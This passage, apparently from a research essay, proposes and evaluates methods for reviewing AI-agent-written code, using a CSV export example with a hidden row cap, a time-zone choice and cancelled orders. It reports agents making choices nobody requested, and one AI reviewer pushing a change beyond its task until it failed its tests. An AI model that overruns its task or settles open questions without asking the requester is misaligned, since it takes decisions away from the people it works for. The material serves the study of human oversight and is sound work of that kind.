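All these methods rely on the reviewer understanding the change, and reviewers are poor judges of whether they do. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, explains that programming used to test understanding, because a developer who didn't understand unfamiliar code usually couldn't change it successfully. A reviewer who approves an agent's change after it has passed the automated checks faces no such test and can wrongly believe they understood it.

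Spinellis connects this to the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. The original experiments used devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and the illusion was stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures. Spinellis expects it to apply to algorithms and program structure too. AI-written code may strengthen it by looking plausible even when faulty. Spinellis also cites research on automation bias, which found that people given automated recommendations become worse at detecting problems the automation failed to address.

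The essay presents no new experiment on code, and its closing advice to be more vigilant is hard to act on. A more concrete approach is to have the approver predict what the system will do in a few cases the request never mentioned, then run them. "What does a customer with 14,000 orders receive?" has a definite answer. An approver who writes "all 14,000" and gets a file with 10,000 has found the cap and learned that their understanding of the system was incomplete. In the Aporia experiment, participants' descriptions of their own programs exposed similar contradictions, but only after they had finished coding.

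Choosing the cases is difficult. A reviewer who already suspects a cap can easily write a question about 14,000 orders. Considering the perspectives of people who will use the file can help, because asking what the accountant or the largest customer will do with it produces cases without requiring the reviewer to guess where the AI made decisions.

### A protocol that combines them

The proposed protocol below combines the more promising parts of these methods. The times are guesses for a change of a few hundred lines.

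| Step | Who does it | Output | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inventory | An AI that did not write the change and has not seen the request | A list of decisions, each with a line number and one alternative, and no verdicts | None |
| 2. First reading | The reviewer, without the title, description, request or inventory | The reviewer's own list of decisions | 8 minutes |
| 3. Comparison | The reviewer, now with the inventory and the request | One combined list, with each decision marked "requested", "existing convention" or "open" | 4 minutes |
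| 4. Prediction | The reviewer | Written predictions for three cases the request did not mention, and the actual results | 5 minutes |
| 5. Settlement | The reviewer and the requester | A decision record showing what they removed, changed or accepted | 5 minutes |
| 6. Ordinary review | The reviewer | Comments on bugs and requested items | 8 minutes |

The reviewer makes a list before seeing the AI's so that the AI's list does not become the new checklist. If eight minutes are not enough for the first reading, the change is probably too large, and the reviewer should ask the agent to split it. Comparing several solutions is not part of the protocol because it takes more work and mostly finds choices that agents make differently. It could be worth adding for a major decision, such as the design of a new database.

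For the CSV export, the reviewer would still know roughly what the change was for from file names such as "orders/export.py". Hiding the request only removes the checklist. On the first reading, the reviewer might note the number 10,000, the email column, the new library and the altered date function. They would probably miss the cancelled orders, but the inventory could include them: "Fetches orders of every status. Alternative: leave out cancelled orders."

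The reviewer could still miss the time zone at the third step. If the rest of the shop's software uses UTC, they may mark it as an existing convention. They could then catch it at the prediction step. With the accountant in mind, they might test an order that a New York customer placed late on 31 December, predict that the file will show that date, and find that it shows 1 January.

In the fifth step, the reviewer could have the agent remove the email addresses, use the language's own CSV tools and restore the date function. The requester would then decide about the cap, the cancelled orders and the time zone. The agent could have asked about these three before writing any code, and acting on the answers may now take more work. If the requester wants every order in the file, for example, the agent may have to rebuild the export.

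The example favors the protocol, because anyone applying it here already knows the six decisions. A reviewer of a real change cannot tell whether the combined list is complete. Only an experiment could show whether the list is better than what an ordinary review finds in the same half hour.

Half an hour is also far too long to spend on every change. Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. A team could reserve the protocol for changes that involve money, personal data or shared code, and apply it to a small random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because whoever sorts the changes may not realise what a change affects.

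A requester who reviews alone can't do the first reading as intended. The AI inventory and the predictions still work, and the requester can answer the open questions immediately.

### Whether AI should replace the human reviewer

*The End of Code Review* argues that agents can already serve every purpose of review: finding bugs, enforcing style, explaining code and keeping a team informed. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and the paper contends that this time achieves little when an agent wrote the code. People approve such code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval only looks like a check. As agents write more code, the queue grows and reviewers read less carefully. The paper proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person only when it is uncertain or the risk is high.

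Much of this is compatible with the evidence that reviewers miss things. But the paper also reserves for people changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". That exception covers many consequential silent decisions, including the one that depends on the accountant's need for local dates. Nothing marks such changes in advance. The CSV export looks like an incremental feature, and the paper requires only an agent's approval for those.

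AI reviewers also miss many errors when they work from the request. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Each model had the issue text, could run code, and reviewed every change at three effort levels. At every level, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes.

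For 32 of the 55, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. These changes look rather like silent decisions, since the agent settled an open point differently from the project's developers. The reviewers had instructions to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so accepting some of these changes was arguably correct. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, and people might have done no better. The reviews cost an average of about nine cents each for the largest model, so they are worth having even if they miss half of the problems.

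Zietsman tested AI reviewers on small functions with one planted bug each and no specification. The results depended on how widely known the broken rule was:

- Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every attempt.
- With five bugs that broke conventions in fields such as insurance and finance, it always caught three, caught one in four attempts out of five, and never caught the last. That function interpolated interest rates in a straight line, contrary to market practice. Each time, Claude raised a concern about sorting and declared the code correct.
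- In a third experiment, four models each reviewed a function five times that broke a rule about which medical diagnosis code may come first. None of the 20 reviews caught it.

These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman designed the bugs to test the hypothesis. But they suggest that AI reviewers will do worst on rules that exist only inside one company, which Zietsman notes a public experiment cannot test. One example is how the shop's accountant works, which a human reviewer from another team might not know either.

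Zietsman proposes writing the requirements as automated tests before relying on any reviewer. Such tests caught every planted bug, but Zietsman wrote them for those exact defects and acknowledges this was an unfair advantage. The approach makes checking against the request far more reliable. However, someone has to think of cancelled orders before writing a test for them, so it helps with silent decisions only to the extent that writing the tests makes people notice them.

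A second model catches more bugs. According to paddo's logs, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found at least one serious bug. The logs are rough, because some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews and a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. They also don't record whether the requester would have wanted something different.

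AI reviewers can even add silent decisions. On 500 programming tasks, the two-agent review by Qiu and Gill raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, however, the agent was asked to add an option to the code that writes tables in a particular text format. Without review, it solved the task with a 24-line change. With review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user read such a table separately, the critic did not object that this was outside the task, and the agent also rewrote part of the reading code. The resulting 32-line change failed the tests. The reviewer's question was reasonable, but it should have been put to the requester rather than answered in code.

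Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, calls the argument for replacing human reviewers an example of the "substitution myth", in which someone divides human work into measurable functions, shows that a machine can perform each one, and declares the person redundant. Allspaw argues that this loses whatever held the functions together. A reviewer may ask whether a change is needed at all. A reviewer's confusion is a finding, because it means the code is too complex or its purpose is unclear. Reviewers also know things that are not in any file, for example that the legal department no longer wants a certain field logged.

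The last point is the most convincing for silent decisions because it explains why a person might object to the email addresses when an agent would not. Agents can receive such information too, but someone has to realise it is relevant and write it down. Allspaw's claim that experienced engineers easily notice what is missing is less persuasive. Braz and colleagues tested participants on a missing range check, and most never found it, even after a warning. Allspaw's reply rests on professional experience and does not measure how often reviewers make these contributions.

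Wang says the Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. According to paddo, changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure automated checks still always need a person, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team also limits its AI reviewer to three rounds, after which the author has to rethink the change. It introduced the limit after one pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight.

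This focuses human attention on the changes where a mistake would do the most damage, but it assumes that people will recognise a bad choice. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Rules based on file paths can also miss connections between folders. At the shop, such a rule would send any change in the billing folder to a person, but the date function that the invoices use is in a shared folder. A person would see the rewrite only if the risk classifier detected the connection.

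## How to measure whether a review method works

A team may find more silent decisions in half an hour with the protocol than in half an hour of ordinary review, or it may just write longer lists. To find out, researchers need to test the protocol on changes whose silent decisions they already know. The same changes would let them make the missing comparison between problems the request mentions and equally serious ones it leaves open.

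### One change, two requests

All reviewers see the same code, but they get different versions of the request. Suppose the CSV export contains ten *seeded decisions*, choices that experimenters put in a change to see whether reviewers raise them. One version of the request sets requirements for five of these decisions, and another sets requirements for the other five, so the 10,000-row cap breaks a requirement for some reviewers and is a silent decision for the rest.

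The experimenters also vary when reviewers see the request. Half read it first, and the other half start with the code alone and get the request after 15 minutes. Everyone hands in a list of concerns at 15 minutes and a final list at 30 minutes. The experimenters randomly assign which request each reviewer gets and whether it comes before or after the code.

The lists from the first 15 minutes might give results like these. The percentages are invented and show the share of seeded decisions that reviewers raised.

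| | Topic in the request | Topic not in the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers who read the request first | 78% | 42% |
| Reviewers who have not seen it yet | 55% | 55% |

The 36-point gap in the top row measures how much it helps to mention a topic in the request. It does not show that the request makes reviewers miss other topics, because a hint about one topic may have no effect on the rest. The right-hand column tests for that effect. Reviewers with the request raised 42% of the decisions it left out, while reviewers without it raised 55% of the same decisions, so having the request lowered the rate by 13 points. If both groups had raised 42%, the request would have helped with the topics it mentioned without making reviewers miss more of the others.

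The two figures in the bottom row should differ only by chance, since these reviewers have seen neither version of the request. A large difference would mean something had gone wrong, such as a comment in the code revealing the request.

The final lists show whether reading the code first helps in practice. Reviewers who get the request late may catch fewer breaches of stated requirements, and a method that leads them to notice the choice of time zone but miss a broken export button is not obviously an improvement.

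Reviewers without the request may also find fewer silent decisions because they understand the code less. A third group could therefore start with one neutral sentence that states the purpose but no requirements, such as "This change lets customers download their orders".

Reviewers might also notice the cap under both requests but complain only when the request forbids it. After collecting the final lists, the experimenters should point to each seeded decision and ask reviewers whether they had noticed it and whether the requester would accept it. Reviewers who object as soon as someone points to the cap had probably missed it. Those who call it sensible made a judgement, which may be wrong but is a different problem from failing to notice the cap.

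Approval decisions alone are too crude a measure because they don't show whether the reviewer noticed the defect. In the tests of AI reviewers by Shen and colleagues, Claude Haiku at its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong changes, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. An experiment that recorded only approvals would count all 28 as failures to notice.

To test the protocol, researchers can compare it with an ordinary review of the same changes that lasts the same length of time. They should add a third group that does an ordinary review after reading one extra sentence, "Look for choices that nobody requested," to see whether the protocol's six steps work better than that sentence alone. A short instruction to look for security problems made a large difference in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues.

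### Deciding in advance which choices are wrong

Experimenters who plant a bug usually know what the correct code looks like. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, tested AI reviewers on eight files with planted defects and used the differences between those files and clean copies as the answer key. One clean copy was missing, and Kwon reports the results with and without that file. A clean copy of the export code would show where the row cap is, but not whether anybody minds it, because a silent decision breaks no stated rule.

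Only requesters can settle which choices are consequential, and they should do so before the first review. The researchers could recruit ten people who run online shops and give them a description of the imaginary shop, the request, and a plain-language list of the choices in the change, each with one alternative. The shop owners say whether they would accept each choice, reject it, or have wanted to be asked first. A choice counts as consequential if at least eight of the ten would reject it or have wanted to be asked, and as harmless if at least eight would accept it without being asked. The researchers leave the rest out of the scoring, so the experiment covers only fairly clear cases, while real reviewers also face many disputed ones.

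The order matters because a requester who has read a complaint about the email column will struggle to say what they would have thought without it. The list should also include many trivial choices, such as the button label, so that requesters don't infer from the questionnaire that every item is a problem.

Reviewers need to know the same facts about the shop as the requesters. But a description that says "the accountant needs local dates" would state a requirement, just as a line in the request would. *The Specification as Quality Gate* acknowledges a similar mistake, where an experiment on AI review turned out to confirm that specifications work. It is safer to describe how the shop operates ("the accountant prepares the yearly figures from order data") and let the reviewer work out what that means for the export.

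The seeded decisions should also come from real agents rather than be invented. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, cite the argument that artificial defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can collect real decisions by giving the same request to several agents and recording what each one chooses.

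Reviewers will raise choices that nobody had listed. The requesters can judge these afterwards, without knowing which group raised them. Letting the researchers decide which comments go beyond the request would be risky, because people may disagree about that. When Shen and colleagues classified findings by whether they went beyond the task's objective, agreement before adjudication was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

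### Detecting more and complaining more

A test of reviewers has to measure both the *hit rate*, which is the share of consequential decisions they raise, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless choices they raise. The hit rate isn't enough by itself because a reviewer who objected to every line would raise every silent decision but be useless.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, written *d′*:

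*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.77 for 78%, −0.20 for 42% and −1.28 for 10%. A *d′* of 0 means reviewers object to harmless choices as often as to consequential ones, so an objection gives no information about whether a choice is consequential.

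If the reviewers who read the request first have a false-alarm rate of 10% for both kinds of topic, their *d′* is about 2.05 (0.77 + 1.28) for topics in the request and about 1.08 (−0.20 + 1.28) for silent decisions. They would then be much worse at telling good choices from bad ones when the request does not cover the topic.

The same two rates also show how readily reviewers complain. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models act, gives the standard formula for this *criterion*:

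*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

A higher *c* means reviewers want more evidence before they object. In the next table, two hypothetical methods each raise the hit rate for silent decisions from 42% to 60%.

| Review method | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary review | 42% | 10% | 1.08 | 0.74 |
| Method A | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Method B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

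Method B helps reviewers see which choices matter, while Method A only makes them object more often. In a change with three consequential decisions and 30 harmless ones, Method A leads reviewers to catch about 0.5 more consequential decisions on average, and to raise three more unfounded objections. That could still be worthwhile if missing a decision does serious harm and an objection takes a minute to answer. But the team could probably get the same result by just telling reviewers to object more often.

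A review method can catch nearly every error and still reject many correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check recommendations, such as a restaurant that had to meet a customer's criteria for price, food and service. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion. For the same recommendations and evidence, the researchers varied only the account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. Across the five models, reviewers caught 99.3% of the flawed recommendations without an account and 100% with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations it rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Someone who counted only the errors caught would have concluded that detailed accounts did no harm. The study had no human reviewers, and the evidence of each error was always on the page, so these results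 are weak evidence of how well people catch silent decisions.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models rejected bad recommendations for the right reason. In 98% of those rejections, the model named the criterion that the recommendation broke. Experiments on code review need the same check, because a reviewer who writes "this export seems risky" has not identified the row cap.

A test of a review method has to measure false alarms separately for topics the request covers and topics it leaves open. The example assumed 10% for both, but reviewers may be more reluctant to criticise something that nobody specified. If they flagged only 2% of the harmless choices on open topics, *d′* for silent decisions would be about 1.85, not far below the 2.05 for requested topics. Most of the gap between the 78% and 42% hit rates would then come from reluctance. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), which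 applies the theory to online ratings, notes that two systems with the same sensitivity can have very different hit rates if one is more conservative. Reluctant reviewers need permission to object, while reviewers who can't tell harmful choices from harmless ones need more information about the shop.

When there are only a few consequential decisions, a reviewer may raise all of them, and *z* is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of decisions, so five hits out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction for the same purpose.

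Unlike a participant in a laboratory experiment, a reviewer doesn't consider one choice at a time. The false-alarm rate depends on how many harmless choices the researchers list, and they could always add more, such as variable names. Comparisons between groups still make sense if the researchers fix the list in advance and use it for everyone, but *d′* values from different studies would not be comparable.

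### Why 400 judgements count as about 210

If 40 reviewers each judge ten seeded decisions, the experiment produces 400 judgements. They are not 400 independent pieces of evidence, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on all ten and a tired one badly on all ten. Statisticians call this *clustering* and correct for it with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of judgements per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer. With ten judgements and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 400 judgements therefore carry as much information as about 210 independent ones (400 / 1.9).

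Adding reviewers helps more than lengthening sessions. Doubling the decisions per reviewer to 20 gives 800 judgements, worth about 276 independent ones, while doubling the number of reviewers gives 800 worth about 421. The correction matters most when researchers compare different groups of people, such as those who read the request first and those who read it later. It matters less when they compare requested and silent topics within one person's review, since tiredness lowers a reviewer's scores on both.

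The experiment needs about 230 independent judgements of silent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 42% and 55% at the usual significance level. Each reviewer judges five silent decisions, so the design effect is 1.4 and each group needs about 64 people. The total of 128 is slightly smaller than either of the two experiments by Braz and colleagues.

Judgements also cluster by decision. If everyone reviews the same ten choices, we can learn a lot about those ten from the experiment but not much about silent decisions in general. For example, one unusually obvious row cap could produce most of the effect.

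Kwon ran several versions of an AI review process three times on each of eight files, giving 24 results per version. A version that reviewed the code once found the planted defect in 14 of its 24 runs, and a version that took a second look found it in 22. If the runs are treated as independent, the difference has a p-value of 0.017, which most journals would accept as significant.

But the three runs on one file usually agreed. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, the AI reviewers found the defect either every time or never, so the repeats added little information. Kwon therefore compared the versions file by file. The version with a second look did better on five files and equally well on three. If there were no difference between the versions, all five differences would point the same way about one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land on the same side. The p-value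 rose to 0.0625, and the result was no longer significant.

Even the gap of eight runs was misleading, because only two of the extra finds came from the second look. The rest were there after the first pass, for which both versions had used identical prompts. Kwon concludes that the design could not show whether there was an effect. More runs on the same eight files would not have helped. Kwon calculates that 12 to 25 files would be needed, depending on the size of the effect.

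Kwon tested AI reviewers, but the lesson applies directly to people. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts and handled the problem better by planting errors that formed 145 clusters and grouping the results by error. An experiment on silent decisions should likewise spread several dozen decisions over different kinds of change and show each reviewer only some of them.

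### Estimating what nobody found

A team reviewing a real change has no answer key, but it can estimate how much its reviewers missed by comparing what two of them found. The method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later check how many of the next catch are marked. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces a version for text errors to the mathematician George Pólya, who in 1975 considered two proofreaders working on the same text.

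Suppose two people review the CSV export separately. One lists 12 decisions, the other lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer finds half of everything, the 10 decisions on the second list are half of the total, which must be about 20. A formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects a bias that this reasoning has with small numbers:

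(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 19

The two lists together contain 16 different decisions, so the code probably contains about three more that neither list includes. This estimate is rough. Its standard error is about 3, using the variance formula for the same estimator in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six capture-recapture methods in a large simulation of code inspections by two people. Chapman's formula, which allows one inspector to be better than the other, did best. Using it to decide whether to inspect the code again worked better than never inspecting again. Real reviews give less reason for confidence. Briand and colleagues applied capture-recapture to reviews by NASA professionals of requirements documents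 with a known set of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also conclude that the method underestimates the number of defects remaining in software.

The estimates tend to be too low because some problems are easier to find than others. Both reviewers notice the easy ones, such as the round number, so the overlap is large and suggests that they have found nearly everything. But the export might also contain ten choices that neither reviewer would question because they look like ordinary code, as the missing condition for cancelled orders does. The formula would still give 19, although the true total would be 29.

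Adding reviewers does not fully solve this problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which publications to include in a review of research. Of the 316 publications that belonged in the review, seven appeared in only one of the nine sets, and people had selected all seven. Without those people, the seven would not have been counted, and nobody knows how many publications all nine sets missed.

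Two reviewers who both work from the request are likely to miss the same decisions, so one of them should read the change without it. This reduces the overlap caused by a shared checklist, but it can also make the estimate too high, because reviewers who look in different places will find few of the same decisions. If the lists of 12 and 10 shared only three decisions, the formula would give about 35. For a team deciding whether to look again, an overestimate usually does less harm than an underestimate.

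A second AI reviewer is likely to add less than a second human reviewer. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models that assessed medical research tended to list the same limitations, while human experts listed different, complementary ones. Two people who both consult an AI may also raise the same points. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that peer reviews of the same scientific paper now overlap more in their criticisms than before. The overlap also rose among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, so AI-written reviews don't explain all of the increase.

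The team must also decide when two comments describe the same decision. "There's a limit here" and "big customers get incomplete files" both refer to the row cap, but a team that matches comments carelessly would count them as two finds and inflate the estimate. Ideally, a third person does the matching without knowing the purpose of the exercise.

The formula is also much less useful when applied only to consequential decisions, because there are so few of them. If one reviewer finds three and the other finds two, the estimated total is 3 if they have two in common, 5 if they have one and 11 if they have none. A team could pool the results of many similar changes, but it should use the figure for any one change only to decide whether to look again, not as a count. There is little practical experience to build on. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that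 most software research had evaluated the models and that reports of practical use were lacking.

### Measures from everyday work

Most teams will judge a review method by figures they already have, rather than run an experiment or pay for two independent reviews. Each of these figures can be misleading.

*Later reversals* are the most direct sign that somebody regrets a decision. A team can count how often it undoes or rewrites part of an approved change within three months, and note whether the request had covered that part. But people reverse only what they notice, and sometimes they reverse a good decision because the business has changed. More attentive reviewers may cause more reversals at first, as they discover old decisions. A team that is rewarded for few reversals can also quietly patch a decision, such as a row cap, instead of reverting it.

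Reversals also depend on how many bad decisions the changes contained before review. Suppose 20 of one team's 100 changes contain a consequential silent decision and reviewers catch 10 of them. In another team, 5 of 100 changes contain one and reviewers catch 1. The second team lets through only 4 of these decisions, compared with the first team's 10, even though its reviewers catch 20% of them rather than 50%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives this relationship for AI-generated answers and recommends comparing review methods only on the same population. A team should therefore randomly assign its own changes to the old and new methods, rather than compare itself with another team or with its own results from last year.

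*Incidents*, such as wrong invoices or leaked addresses, are harder to ignore than reversals but too rare to be useful for comparing methods. If 1% of changes cause an incident and a new method halves that rate, a team needs roughly 4,700 changes under each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Incidents also come late, sometimes long after the team has switched to another agent. A team can still learn from each incident report by checking whether the harmful choice was in the request, because even a few cases can show what kind of decision reviewers keep missing.

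A team can take a random sample of approved changes each month, have someone who hasn't seen them list the decisions in each, and ask the requesters which decisions they would have rejected. This takes time, and the requesters will sometimes judge with hindsight, but it can catch a problem like the cap before a customer with 14,000 orders runs into it.

*Review time* is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A very short review of a large change is a fair warning sign, but a long one does not prove careful reading, since a reviewer can leave the page open while doing something else. Gong and colleagues found that agents' pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions took 3.5 times as long to merge. Some of that time may have gone into working out what the change was, and some may have been waiting.

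Review records increasingly mix human and AI activity. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests by AI agents that an AI had also reviewed. The median time to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the reviewer and author were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. If a team doesn't exclude these reviews, its time to first review will mostly measure how fast its AI reviewer starts. AI reviews also distort comment counts, which were already a weak sign of attention. Setting a target for comments makes this worse, since Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors who must find a certain number of defects may be tempted to find just enough to pass. A target of three silent decisions per change would produce many comments about trivial decisions, such as button labels.

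*Knowledge tests after approval* come closest to measuring whether the reviewer knew what was in the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a demanding version for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors select a piece of work and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. The participants may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. If nobody can explain an important part of the work, releases that depend on it stop until somebody can.

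People could cheat on an audit by studying the code just before the meeting or by reading out answers that an AI wrote. To prevent this, the proposal has auditors give short notice, ask unseen questions, and follow up in ways that expose rehearsed answers. Auditors would also look for records made at the time of the work, because the audit is meant to test whether people understood the work when they approved it. Failing an audit should not affect anyone's performance review, so that people have less reason to cheat. Nobody has tried the scheme yet.

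A software team could use a much smaller version of the protocol. The day after approving a change, the reviewer answers three questions like those in the prediction step, without access to the code. The team can test a random sample of changes instead of every one. By Bodkin and colleagues' calculation, if reviewers fail to understand one change in ten, 22 tests have a 90% chance of including at least one such change. If they fail to understand one in 20, the team needs 45 tests for the same chance.

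A right answer is less informative than a wrong one, because the reviewer may know that the dates are in UTC without realizing that this is a problem for the accountant. Questions also become predictable. If they always concern limits and time zones, reviewers will learn to check those, and the test becomes another checklist. The requester or someone who uses the feature should therefore write some of the questions.

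The tests may also change the behaviour they measure. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. A team that introduces the protocol and the tests in the same month could credit the protocol with an improvement that came from reviewers knowing they would be questioned. Reviewers who use the old method therefore need to take the same tests.
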